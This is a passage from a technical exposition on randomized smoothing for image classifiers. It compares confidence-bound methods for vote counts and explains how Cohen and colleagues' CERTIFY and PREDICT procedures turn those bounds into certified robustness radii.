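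This protection is weaker when the probabilities are near one half. Skewness is small there, and the jumps from whole-number counts can outweigh it. At $a = 0.0005$ this can happen for probabilities between about 0.35 and 0.65, and the range is wider for larger $a$. The cat photograph falls within it. With a failure probability of 0.005 for each one-sided bound, Goodman's lower bound for cat's 640 votes is 0.6001 and the exact one is 0.5998. If the true probability were just below 0.6001, Goodman's bound would fail about 0.53% of the time, slightly more than the 0.50% that a strict guarantee allows.

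When $p_A$ is below one half, as can happen when many classes share the votes, the correction has the wrong sign for the lower bound. This matters for certificates that bound the runner-up separately. For $p_A = 0.2$ and 1,000 votes, a lower bound that should fail 0.05% of the time fails about 0.064% of the time, with some variation because vote counts are whole numbers. With 100 votes, the failure rate is roughly double the intended rate.

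### Exact bounds for each class

The Clopper–Pearson bound avoids these errors by using the binomial distribution itself. Let $N$ be a binomial count from $n$ votes and $n_i$ the observed count for class $i$. The lower bound $L$ and the upper bound $U$, each with failure probability $a$, solve

$$P(N \ge n_i \mid p = L) = a, \qquad P(N \le n_i \mid p = U) = a.$$

$L$ is the lowest class probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one is still plausible, and $U$ is the highest at which a count at least as low is still plausible. If the class has no votes, $L$ is 0, and if it has all of them, $U$ is 1.

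The guarantee follows from the definition. The lower bound exceeds the true $p$ only if, under $p$, the probability of a count at least as large as the observed one is below $a$. The counts that meet this condition form a right tail with total probability less than $a$. The argument uses no approximation, so it holds for every $n$ and $p$. The upper bound works the same way in the left tail.

Software usually finds the bounds from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

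$$L = \text{the } a \text{ quantile of } \mathrm{Beta}(n_i,\; n-n_i+1),$$

$$U = \text{the } 1-a \text{ quantile of } \mathrm{Beta}(n_i+1,\; n-n_i).$$

The parameters differ by one between the two lines. Chafaï and Concordet (2008), in *Confidence regions for the multinomial parameter with small sample size*, give the first line's parameters for both limits, which would make the upper limit too low. No software is needed at the extremes, where a class with no votes has the upper bound $1 - a^{1/n}$ and a class with every vote has the lower bound $a^{1/n}$.

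Applying these bounds to each class, with $\alpha$ divided among the classes, gives simultaneous intervals whose coverage never falls below $1-\alpha$. Goodman's intervals use the same union bound and differ only in using normal tails instead of exact binomial ones.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra width of exact intervals and for the number of additional observations needed to offset it. To a first approximation, each limit moves outward by half a vote, or 0.0005 on the probability scale for 1,000 votes. Randomising the bound can remove this extra width. For the cat photograph, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and two-sided intervals for all ten classes, the exact lower limit for cat is 0.596 and the exact upper limit for dog is 0.248. Goodman's limits are the same to three decimals. For ship, which received no votes, the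 exact upper limit is 0.0060 and Goodman's is 0.0078.

Goodman's method no longer saves a meaningful amount of time in certification. Its formula needs only a square root, which made it easier to compute in 1965 than limits based on the tails of a binomial distribution. A computer now finds both in well under a second, and drawing the votes takes far longer. Goodman's intervals are about as wide as the exact ones or, for very rare and very common classes, wider on the side the certificate uses, and they lack the finite-sample guarantee.

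### One width for every class

Fitzpatrick and Scott proposed a quicker method in 1987. A class probability's variance term, $p(1-p)$, is never larger than 1/4, so they use 1/4 for every class and set the limits at

$$\hat p_i \pm \frac{c}{2\sqrt n}.$$

The constant $c$ does not depend on the number of classes because the probabilities add up to one, so only a few of them can be large. For a rare class, the fixed width is many standard deviations, and the chance that the interval misses the true probability is negligible. Almost all of the risk comes from the two or three most common classes, however many classes there are.

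For $\alpha$ up to 0.016, SAS gives $c^2$ as the upper $\alpha/2$ point of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which is what the union bound requires for two classes that split the votes evenly. For $\alpha$ between 0.016 and 0.15, it gives 8/9 of the upper $\alpha/3$ point. This corresponds to three equally common classes, each with a variance term of 2/9, which is 8/9 of the 1/4 for two evenly split classes.

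Some descriptions of the method use the ordinary normal multiplier, which is 1.96 at a nominal 95%. Fitzpatrick and Scott showed that this guarantees only about 88.7% coverage in large samples. *Exact Confidence Coefficients of Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* reports similar worst-case coverage for three classes, with 87.8% at five votes and 91.1% at 100. Coverage is lowest when two classes each have around 40% of the votes. Rare classes do not cause low coverage here, as they do for Goodman's intervals.

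At $\alpha = 0.05$ the proper constant is 2.26, which gives a half-width of 0.036 for 1,000 votes. The lower limit for cat is then 0.604 and the upper limit for dog is 0.246, both slightly tighter than Goodman's two-sided limits of 0.596 and 0.248. For ship, the upper limit of 0.036 is more than four times Goodman's. The fixed-width intervals compare better with Goodman's as the number of classes grows. With a thousand classes and $\alpha = 0.001$, they are narrower for shares between about 0.15 and 0.85. Goodman's intervals are narrower outside that range, which includes the photographs with the largest certified radii, where the winner's share is close to one.

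### Intervals from a simulated repetition

Sison and Glaz also give every class the same width but let the data decide how large it should be. They treat the observed shares as if they were the true probabilities and ask how far a new set of counts would stray from the observed ones. The method then finds the whole number $c$ for which the chance that every new count stays within $c$ votes of the old one is just below $1-\alpha$, while for $c+1$ it is above. The limits for class $i$ are

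$$\hat p_i - \frac{c}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat p_i + \frac{c+2\gamma}{n},$$

where $\gamma$ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that shows how far $1-\alpha$ lies between the two chances. The upper side is longer to allow for skewness.

The difficult step is computing the joint probability, since the counts depend on one another. Sison and Glaz use a result that Bruce Levin published in 1981. Independent Poisson counts with means $n\hat p_i$ become multinomial once their total is known to be $n$. If $V_i$ are such counts, $V$ is their total and $W$ is the total when each $V_i$ is restricted to its allowed range from $b_i$ to $a_i$, then

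$$P(\text{all new counts in range}) = \frac{P(W=n)}{P(V=n)} \prod_{i=1}^{K} P(b_i \le V_i \le a_i).$$

Everything on the right is easy to compute except $P(W=n)$, for which they use a normal approximation with corrections for skewness and heavy tails. A second method, based on an inequality for negatively dependent counts, did equally well but took more computing time, so they recommend the first.

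Sison and Glaz's method uses the joint distribution directly, so it avoids the extra width that a union bound adds. In an example with 467 crimes classified by day of the week, its intervals are 8.5 percentage points wide, while Goodman's are between 8.1 and 9.6. The box formed by its seven intervals has about 12% less volume than Goodman's. Sison and Glaz also found that reaching a fixed volume would take 750 observations with their method and 946 with Goodman's. May and Johnson found that the method performs well when the counts are spread fairly evenly over many categories, and the statsmodels manual suggests it for seven or more.

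Votes in smoothing are seldom spread evenly, and the Sison–Glaz method can fail badly when one class dominates. If one class has received every vote, a new batch drawn from the observed shares would be identical, so the method finds almost no uncertainty. *Exact Confidence Coefficients of Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* reports 30.9% coverage for nominal 95% intervals with 25 observations and three classes of probability 0.0031, 0.9824 and 0.0145. All 25 observations fall in the second class in 64% of such samples. The intervals must be wrong in that case, since coverage would otherwise be at least 64%. A certificate built on them would therefore be least reliable for the inputs on which the classifier seems most certain. Sison–Glaz is nevertheless the default in the R function by Villacorta Iglesias and Signorell, so a user has to select another method by name.

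### Exact regions for all classes together

A joint confidence region is a set of complete lists of class probabilities, rather than a separate range for each class. Chafaï and Concordet construct one that is valid at every sample size:

1. Take any candidate list of class probabilities and compute the multinomial probability of every possible table of $n$ votes.
2. Collect the tables in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches $1-\alpha$.
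3. Keep the candidate if the observed table is among those collected.

The region consists of all candidates that pass. It excludes the true probabilities only if the observed table is missing from the collection for those probabilities, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. The calculation does not require a normal approximation or a union bound.

Chafaï and Concordet compared this region with a large-sample score region for three classes and 5, 10 or 20 observations. The exact region's coverage stayed very close to 95%, while the score region's could be much lower. Their average volumes were comparable, and with five observations the exact region was often smaller. In one of their examples, a laboratory tested ten samples of *E. coli* against ampicillin and found eight sensitive, two intermediate and none resistant. The 95% region still includes resistant proportions of up to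 30%.

Malloy, Tripathy and Nowak (2020), in *Optimal Confidence Regions for the Multinomial Parameter*, proved that no other valid method produces regions with a smaller average volume, provided that ties between equally probable tables are broken one at a time. In their proof, the volumes of the regions for all possible tables add up to the number of tables the method accepts for each list of probabilities, integrated over all lists. For each list, accepting the most probable tables first reaches a total probability of $1-\alpha$ with the fewest tables, which minimizes the total volume and therefore the average.

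This optimality is only partly relevant to certification. The average gives equal weight to every possible table, including the many in which the votes are spread over all ten classes. Also, a certificate depends on how low $p_A$ and how high $p_B$ can be, and a region with a small volume can still extend far in those two directions.

Computation is the larger obstacle, because the work grows roughly as $n^K$. For five classes and 50 observations there are 316,251 possible tables, and Malloy and colleagues could check one candidate in about two seconds on a laptop. For ten classes and 1,000 votes there are about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tables, and computing the region requires checking many candidates.

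*Exact Minimum-Volume Confidence Set Intersection for Multinomial Outcomes* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the regions can also be nonconvex and may even be disconnected, so the lowest $p_A$ in a region is hard to find. The paper solves a narrower problem, deciding whether the regions for two observed tables overlap. In one of its examples, two samples of eight observations have counts of (1, 6, 1) and (2, 1, 5). At $\alpha = 0.17$ the large-sample regions do not overlap, which suggests that the two sources differ, but the exact regions do overlap.

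Their algorithm works with the logarithms of the ratios between class probabilities. In these coordinates, the candidates under which one table is more probable than another lie on one side of a straight line. The algorithm can therefore divide the plane into triangles, bound the relevant probabilities over each whole triangle, and subdivide the triangles where those bounds don't settle the answer. It returns a proven yes, a proven no, or "uncertain" if the case is too close to decide. The method is efficient for three classes and extends to more, but the number of tables grows steeply with $K$.

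### The methods compared

The limits in this table are for the 1,000 votes on the cat photograph, with two-sided intervals at a nominal joint level of 95%.

| Method | Guarantee | Cat, lower limit | Dog, upper limit | Ship, upper limit | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman | Large samples only; with ten classes, coverage can fall to 40% or less, through the lower limits of rare classes | 0.596 | 0.248 | 0.008 | One square root per class |
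| Fitzpatrick–Scott | Large samples only, for any number of classes | 0.604 | 0.246 | 0.036 | One constant for all classes |
| Sison–Glaz | Approximate; coverage of 31% in one case with a dominant class | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.03 | A short search for $c$ |
| Clopper–Pearson with a union bound | At least 95% for every $n$ and every set of class probabilities | 0.596 | 0.248 | 0.006 | Two beta quantiles per class |
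| Exact joint region | At least 95% for every $n$ and every set of class probabilities, with the smallest average volume | Not practical | Not practical | Not practical | About $3 \times 10^{21}$ tables for each candidate |

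## From vote counts to a certified radius

Votes on a photograph give bounds on the class probabilities at that photograph, but a certificate concerns altered versions of it, on which nobody has drawn any votes. Cohen and colleagues bridged this gap with a theorem that turns the two leading class probabilities into a distance. Let $\delta$ be any change to the input $x$, and let $\|\delta\|$ be its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The smoothed classifier returns the same label at $x+\delta$ as at $x$ whenever $\|\delta\| < R$, where

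$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which the variable falls with probability $p$. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0, $\Phi^{-1}(0.975)$ is 1.96 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.025)$ is −1.96.

Suppose the vote shares for the cat photograph were the true class probabilities, with 0.64 for cat and 0.21 for dog. The two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are then 0.358 and −0.806, and the radius is $0.58\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.29. For scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

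The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to a neural network of any size or design. The radius is proportional to $\sigma$ when the class probabilities are fixed, but they usually change with $\sigma$ because more noise makes the copies harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers labelled 67% of ImageNet test images correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

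The number of pixels does not appear in the formula either. A fixed distance is a weaker guarantee for a larger image, because the change can be spread over more pixels, but larger images can also be classified under more noise. Averaging every two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise. With this step added, a classifier built for small images can handle images of twice the width and height with twice the noise, which doubles its certified radius.

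### Why the worst case has parallel planes

The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud of normally distributed points, and the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ form the same cloud moved by $\delta$. The probability of "cat" at $x$ is the share of the original cloud in the region where the base classifier predicts "cat", and the probability at $x+\delta$ is the share of the moved cloud in that same region. The region could have any shape that holds a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, so the proof finds the one whose share falls the most when the cloud moves.

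At any point $z$, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original one is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta^{\top}(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$, so points with equal ratios form planes perpendicular to $\delta$. The ratio rises steadily from one plane to the next.

The worst region for cat is everything on the low side of one such plane. Any other region with the same share of the original cloud must include some points beyond the plane and leave out an equal share of points before it. Swapping the included points for the omitted ones keeps cat's probability at $x$ unchanged but lowers it at $x+\delta$, because it replaces high-ratio points with low-ratio ones. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two distributions.

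The same argument, turned round, gives the worst region for the runner-up, which is everything on the high side of a second plane. In the worst case, the base classifier therefore divides the space with two parallel planes. Cat lies at one end and dog at the other, and the remaining classes fill the slab between them. After the shift, the probabilities of the two leaders satisfy

$$P(\text{cat}) \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right), \qquad P(\text{dog}) \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

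Cat is certain to stay ahead as long as the left-hand bound exceeds the right-hand one, and rearranging that condition gives $\|\delta\| < R$. In the example, a change of length $0.5\sigma$ can lower cat's probability from 0.64 to no less than 0.444 and raise dog's from 0.21 to no more than 0.380. Both bounds reach 0.411 at $0.58\sigma$, so the guarantee covers only changes shorter than that.

Cohen and colleagues also point to a more general result, published soon after their own by two other groups. For any class with probability $p(x)$ at $x$, $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. The leader's value can fall at that rate while the runner-up's rises equally fast, so the gap between them shrinks by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Dividing the initial gap by this rate gives $R$ again.

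### The sense in which the radius is the best possible

$R$ is the largest radius one can certify from the class probabilities alone. For any change $\delta$ longer than $R$, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier, with two parallel planes as its decision boundaries, that has exactly the given $p_A$ and $p_B$ at $x$ but whose smoothed label differs at $x+\delta$. The result also rules out certifying any larger set that contains the ball of radius $R$, such as a ball with a bulge in one direction.

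A smoothed classifier can be far more robust than its certificate. A two-class linear classifier does change its label just beyond $R$, since its boundary is a single plane and the certified radius equals the distance to it, but other classifiers may not. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and the base classifier returns "dog" within 0.668 of zero and "cat" everywhere else. At zero, cat receives 50.4% of the votes, so the certified radius is only 0.01. Yet dog's share is largest at zero and falls in both directions, so the smoothed classifier returns "cat" for every input. Class probabilities at a single point cannot distinguish this classifier from a fragile one. Certifying a larger radius would require further information about the base classifier, which more votes at the same input would not supply.

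### Bounds in place of probabilities

The formula needs $p_A$ and $p_B$, which nobody knows. Confidence bounds can replace them because $\Phi^{-1}$ is an increasing function, so $R$ rises with $p_A$ and falls with $p_B$. Let $\underline{p_A}$ be a lower bound on the top class's probability and $\overline{p_B}$ an upper bound on the probability of every other class. If both bounds hold, then

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\right) \le \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

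When all the bounds hold, sampling error can only shrink the certified radius. A certificate can be false only if at least one bound fails, so if the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the chance of a false certificate is at most $\alpha$. The actual chance is often lower, because a certificate based on a failed bound can still be true if the smoothed classifier is more robust than the theorem can show.

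If all the bounds hold and the lower bound for cat is above the upper bounds for all the other classes, cat must also have the highest class probability. If the lower bound for cat is below the largest of those upper bounds, the formula gives a negative number and there is no certificate.

*Position* (2025), a critique of what certificates contribute to security, states the radius in this form and cites Goodman's 1965 article for the two confidence bounds. For the cat photograph, Goodman's one-sided bounds at a joint 95% level were 0.600 for cat and 0.245 for dog, which give a radius of $0.47\sigma$. The raw vote shares would give $0.58\sigma$.

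### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues use a simpler method that needs only one bound. Their procedure, CERTIFY, takes a base classifier, an input $x$, a noise level $\sigma$, two sample sizes $n_0$ and $n$, and a failure probability $\alpha$. It has five steps:

1. Draw $n_0$ noisy copies of $x$ and count the base classifier's votes. The experiments used $n_0 = 100$.
2. Select the class with the most votes and discard these counts.
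3. Draw $n$ new noisy copies, 100,000 in the experiments, and count the votes for the selected class.
4. Compute the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ from that count, with failure probability $\alpha$.
5. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return the class with the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius in the last step comes from setting $\overline{p_B} = 1 - \underline{p_A}$. Class probabilities add up to one, so if cat has at least 0.59, no other class can have more than 0.41. The upper bound holds whenever the lower one does, and the whole of $\alpha$ can go to the lower bound. Since the normal curve is symmetric, $\Phi^{-1}(1-p) = -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and the formula simplifies to

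$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) + \Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})\right) = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}).$$

The substitution reduces the radius only slightly when nearly all the votes outside the leading class go to a single class, which Cohen and colleagues found to be much more common than an even spread. The reduction is larger for the cat photograph, where eight other classes share 15% of the votes. At $\alpha = 0.001$, cat's 640 votes out of 1,000 give a lower bound of about 0.59 and a radius of $0.23\sigma$. Bounding $p_B$ separately can recover part of the lost radius.

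CERTIFY can abstain for several reasons, and its output does not distinguish between them. The first sample may have selected the wrong class, in which case the second sample will seldom give that class a lower bound above one half. The leading class may have a probability below one half. Or there may be too few votes, as with 540 out of 1,000, for which the lower bound is only 0.49.

For the fourth step, Cohen and colleagues suggest a statsmodels function that returns a two-sided interval, so they pass it $2\alpha$ and keep only the lower end. Passing $\alpha$ instead gives a bound with failure probability $\alpha/2$, which is valid but makes the radius smaller than necessary.

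Discarding votes can inflate the certified radius. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examines released code that discards votes in which the base classifier has low confidence and divides by the number kept. The resulting bound applies to cat's share among confident votes, but the half-space argument requires its share among all noisy copies. Suppose 400 of 1,000 votes are discarded and 590 of the other 600 go to cat. Ignoring sampling error, cat's 98.3% share of the kept votes would give a radius of about $2.13\sigma$. Among all 1,000 copies, cat has 59% and each rival at most 1%, so the theorem supports only $1.28\sigma$.

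### Why the second sample must be new

The class with the most votes in a batch usually leads partly by chance, so its share of the votes tends to overstate its probability. With ten equally likely classes and 100 votes, each class receives 10 votes on average, but the leader receives about 15. In this example, a 95% lower bound is too high at most 5% of the time if the class is chosen in advance, but in at least a third of batches if the bound is computed for whichever class leads.

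Drawing a new sample after the class is chosen removes this bias. The count for that class in the new sample is binomial, so the bound keeps its stated failure probability. This guarantee holds even if the class was a poor choice. A poor choice usually leads to abstention, so $n_0$ can be small. If the shares in the table were the true probabilities for the cat photograph, dog would tie or beat cat in fewer than one in 100,000 batches of 100 votes.

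If CERTIFY reused the votes, its threshold of one half would limit the chance of a false certificate to at most $2\alpha$, double the original limit. Only one class can receive more than half of the votes, and a class with a probability well below one half hardly ever does. The chance comes close to $2\alpha$ when two classes each have a probability near one half, since either could receive enough extra votes by luck to produce a false certificate. A procedure that certifies leaders with less than half of the votes lacks this protection and must correct for the number of classes or draw a new sample.

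The two-sample design is still standard. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes it as the typical implementation. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses it with the same Clopper–Pearson bound for perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that help software recognise altered copies of an image.

### An example with 990 votes out of 1,000

Suppose the first sample has selected cat, and 990 of 1,000 new votes also go to cat. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the 0.001 quantile of the beta distribution with parameters 990 and 11, which is 0.976. Since this is above one half, CERTIFY returns "cat" with the radius

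$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.976) = 1.98\sigma.$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$ this radius is 0.99. If the true probability were the observed share of 0.99, the radius would be $2.33\sigma$, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by about 15%. Goodman's formula with the same one-sided failure probability gives a bound of 0.975 and a slightly smaller radius, $1.95\sigma$.

The radius is sensitive to small differences in probability near one because $\Phi^{-1}$ is steep there. Raising the lower bound from 0.60 to 0.61 adds $0.03\sigma$ to the radius, while raising it from 0.976 to 0.986 adds $0.22\sigma$. The radius is finite even when the vote is unanimous, and its maximum depends on $n$ and $\alpha$.

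### Earlier certificates

Two earlier papers used the same kind of noise but proved smaller radii. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer et al., 2018) introduced the approach. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the output of a randomised algorithm, and the paper applied the same inequalities to small changes in an image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li et al., 2018) then obtained a larger radius using Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

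With bounds of 0.976 and 0.024, as in the example above, the radius is about $0.53\sigma$ from the differential privacy formula, $1.61\sigma$ from the Rényi formula, and $1.98\sigma$ from the formula of Cohen and colleagues. All three use the same votes and confidence bounds, so the differences come entirely from the proofs. No proof can improve on the radius from Cohen and colleagues without using more information.

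### Prediction without a radius

A user who only wants the smoothed classifier's label needs far fewer votes. Cohen and colleagues' second procedure, PREDICT, draws $n$ votes, takes the two highest counts, $n_A$ and $n_B$, and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have split those $n_A + n_B$ votes so unevenly. If the two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of at most $\alpha$, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise, it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's label is at most $\alpha$.

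The leader does not need a majority to pass the test. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016), the source of the test, illustrates it with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in which Donald Trump had 276 supporters and Ted Cruz 214. If the two had been equally popular, a split of their 490 supporters at least this uneven would have had a probability of 0.006. The poll therefore confirms Trump's lead at $\alpha = 0.05$, although he had only 31% of the total. PREDICT would abstain on the same counts at $\alpha = 0.001$. At that level, if the top two classes have 100 votes between them, the leader needs at least 67.

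Unlike CERTIFY, which draws a new sample after selection, PREDICT uses the same votes to choose the two leading classes and to compare them. Although reusing votes can invalidate a test, Hung and Fithian show that PREDICT returns a wrong class with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the number of classes. This is much stronger than the union bound. Any one wrong class can pass the test with probability at most $\alpha/2$, and there are $K-1$ wrong classes, so the union bound is $4.5\alpha$ for ten classes and about $500\alpha$ for a thousand.

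The argument starts from a case in which the wrong class, say dog, leads the count. It holds fixed the combined votes of dog and one rival, as well as the counts of all other classes. If dog and the rival were equally probable, each of their combined votes would be a fair coin toss. But we test dog only because it came out ahead, so only splits that put dog ahead are possible. When the rival is the observed runner-up, these splits make up half of the distribution. Dividing the one-sided tail probability by one half doubles it, which gives exactly the ordinary two-sided p-value. The two-sided test therefore already corrects for choosing the leader after seeing the votes.

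To declare dog the top class, we must show that it is more probable than every other class, which requires a test against each one. Dog passes all the tests if the largest p-value is below the significance level. Hung and Fithian prove that the largest p-value always comes from the comparison with the observed runner-up, so only that test is needed. The proof relies on the fact that, when classes are equally probable, an even division of the votes is more likely than an uneven one.

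The error bound does not depend on the number of classes. Only one class leads any given batch, so the cases in which dog, frog or deer wrongly leads cannot overlap. In each case the test passes with probability at most $\alpha$. The overall error is therefore at most $\alpha$ times the probability that a wrong class leads, and so at most $\alpha$.

The test also adapts to the votes, because the lead it requires is roughly a normal multiplier times $\sqrt{n_A+n_B}$. The best earlier method, published by Gupta and Nagel in 1967, requires a lead based on $\sqrt n$. The difference is large when many classes share the votes. In one of Hung and Fithian's comparisons, a candidate has 30% support among 50 respondents and nine others share the rest equally. Their test confirms the leader about 30% of the time, and the older method does so about 10% of the time.

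Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, found two errors in Hung and Fithian's paper. Hung and Fithian claim that a user could raise $\alpha$ by a factor of $K/(K-1)$ without losing the guarantee. This fails when two classes are tied for first place and the others have no chance, because the test then already errs with probability $\alpha$. This error does not affect PREDICT, which does not use the higher level. Sood also shows that the guarantee for batches in which a particular class leads can fail when several counts may be exactly equal. Cohen and colleagues' proof for PREDICT relies on a guarantee of this kind, so it has a gap. The practical effect is probably small, since PREDICT abstains whenever the two highest counts are equal, and ties for first place are rare in large batches.

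PREDICT is much faster than CERTIFY. On ImageNet, a prediction from 100 votes took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate from 100,000 took 110 seconds. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, the same time that *RRISE* (2026) gives for the standard method. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, PREDICT abstained on 12% of test images at 100 votes, 4% at 1,000 and 1% at 10,000. Most of the images it abstained on at 100 votes were ones that the smoothed classifier labels wrongly, so accuracy was 65%, only four points lower than with 10,000 votes.

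An attacker can still make PREDICT abstain without leaving the certified radius. The certificate guarantees that cat remains the most probable class, but near the edge its lead may be too small to detect with a modest number of votes. In the worst case for the cat photograph, cat and dog each have a probability of about 0.41 at the edge. Cohen and colleagues note that a variant of the theorem could guarantee a minimum lead within a smaller radius. In the example with 990 votes, cat is guaranteed at least 55% of the class probability up to a distance of $1.85\sigma$, and a bare majority up to $1.98\sigma$.

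## How many class probabilities must be bounded at once

CERTIFY bounds a single class probability, $p_A$, and subtracts that bound from 1 to bound the runner-up. It can therefore use all of $\alpha$ for one bound, but it never certifies a class that lacks a majority of the votes. Bounding the runner-up separately removes that restriction but requires dividing $\alpha$, either into two shares, for the two probabilities in the radius formula, or into $K$ shares, one for each class. Researchers disagree about whether two shares are enough, and the answer depends on whether the class to be certified is chosen before or after seeing the votes.

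### A vote without a majority

Suppose a base classifier with ten classes labels 10,000 noisy copies of an image, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. Class A receives 4,600 votes, class B 2,200 and class C 1,500, and the other seven classes share the remaining 1,700. A is clearly ahead, but its lower bound is only 0.445 even if all of $\alpha$ is used for that bound, so CERTIFY abstains. If $p_A$ is 0.46, more votes would not help, because the lower bound would rise towards 0.46 as $n$ grows and stay below one half.

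Goodman's two-sided intervals put $p_A$ at no less than 0.441 and $p_B$ at no more than 0.237. The radius is then

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.441) - \Phi^{-1}(0.237)\right) = 0.25 \times (-0.149 + 0.717) = 0.142.$$

Both values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are negative, but the radius depends only on the gap between them.

Two-sided intervals waste half of $\alpha$ here, because the certificate uses only one side of each. If A was chosen beforehand, the lower bound for A and the upper bounds for the nine other classes can each have a failure probability of 0.0001. If two bounds are enough, each can have a failure probability of 0.0005.

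| How $\alpha$ is spent | Failure probability per bound | Lower bound for A | Upper bound for B | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bound | 0.001 | 0.445 | 0.555, by subtraction | None |
| $K$ shares, two-sided (Goodman) | 0.00005 | 0.441 | 0.237 | 0.142 |
| $K$ shares, one-sided | 0.0001 | 0.442 | 0.236 | 0.143 |
| Two shares, one-sided | 0.0005 | 0.444 | 0.234 | 0.146 |
| No allowance for sampling error | – | 0.460 | 0.220 | 0.168 |

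All the bounds in the table come from Goodman's formula with the stated failure probability. Clopper–Pearson bounds would change each radius by less than 0.001. Without the second bound, there would be no certificate. Splitting the failure probability into ten shares instead of two changes the radius by less than 3%.

The second bound also helps on average. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, by Václav Voráček, compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At $\sigma = 1$, the average certified radius was 0.50 with one bound and 0.61 with two. Splitting $\alpha$ unequally between the bounds made no significant difference.

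The advantage of bounding every class separately depends on how the votes are spread. Delattre and colleagues found that separate bounds certified more images than the single bound when the noise was strong, and fewer when it was weak. Strong noise scatters the votes over many classes, so subtracting the top class's lower bound from 1 greatly overstates $p_B$. Under weak noise, one rival often takes nearly all the remaining votes, and the extra bounds use part of $\alpha$ without adding anything.

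In such cases, dividing $\alpha$ into two shares reduces the radius only slightly. When 990 of 1,000 votes go to A and the other ten all go to one rival, the single bound gives a radius of $1.98\sigma$, two shares give $1.96\sigma$, and a thousand shares give $1.82\sigma$. Someone who divides $\alpha$ may also replace the rival's upper bound with one minus A's lower bound whenever that is lower, because it holds whenever A's lower bound does. But it is not safe to also compute CERTIFY's radius at the full $\alpha$ and report the larger radius, because the chance of a false certificate could then reach $1.5\alpha$.

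### The price of many classes

Dividing $\alpha$ by $K$ instead of by two widens each bound, so keeping the same width requires more votes. At $\alpha = 0.001$, a one-sided bound on a class with plenty of votes requires 28% more votes for ten classes, 68% more for a hundred and about 2.1 times as many for a thousand.

The increase in votes is smaller than at $\alpha = 0.05$, where bounding a thousand classes takes about four times as many votes as bounding two. In the example above, a classifier with a thousand classes and the same counts for A and B would have a radius of 0.136, compared with 0.146 when only two shares are bounded. Doubling Cohen and colleagues' 100,000 votes would add almost two minutes per ImageNet photograph.

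### Why two bounds suffice when the class is chosen first

Suppose that A is fixed before the votes are drawn, as it is when an earlier sample selects it. The true runner-up is the class with the highest class probability apart from A. Nobody knows which class that is, but the image, the base classifier and the noise level determine it, and the votes have no influence on it. The argument for two shares has four steps:

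1. The lower bound for A is above $p_A$ with probability at most $\alpha/2$.
2. The upper bound for the true runner-up is below $p_B$ with probability at most $\alpha/2$.
3. By the union bound, neither error occurs with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
4. The certificate uses the highest upper bound among all classes other than A. The true runner-up is one of those classes, so the highest upper bound is at least as high as its own, and therefore at least $p_B$.

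The observed runner-up has the highest of these upper bounds because the bounds rise with the counts. If C were the true runner-up in the example, B's 2,200 votes would still give a higher upper bound than C's 1,500, and the certificate would only be weaker than necessary. The certificate remains valid even if the bounds for the other classes fail. The argument also covers the case where another class is more probable than A. If neither error occurs, A's lower bound then cannot exceed the highest upper bound, so the procedure abstains.

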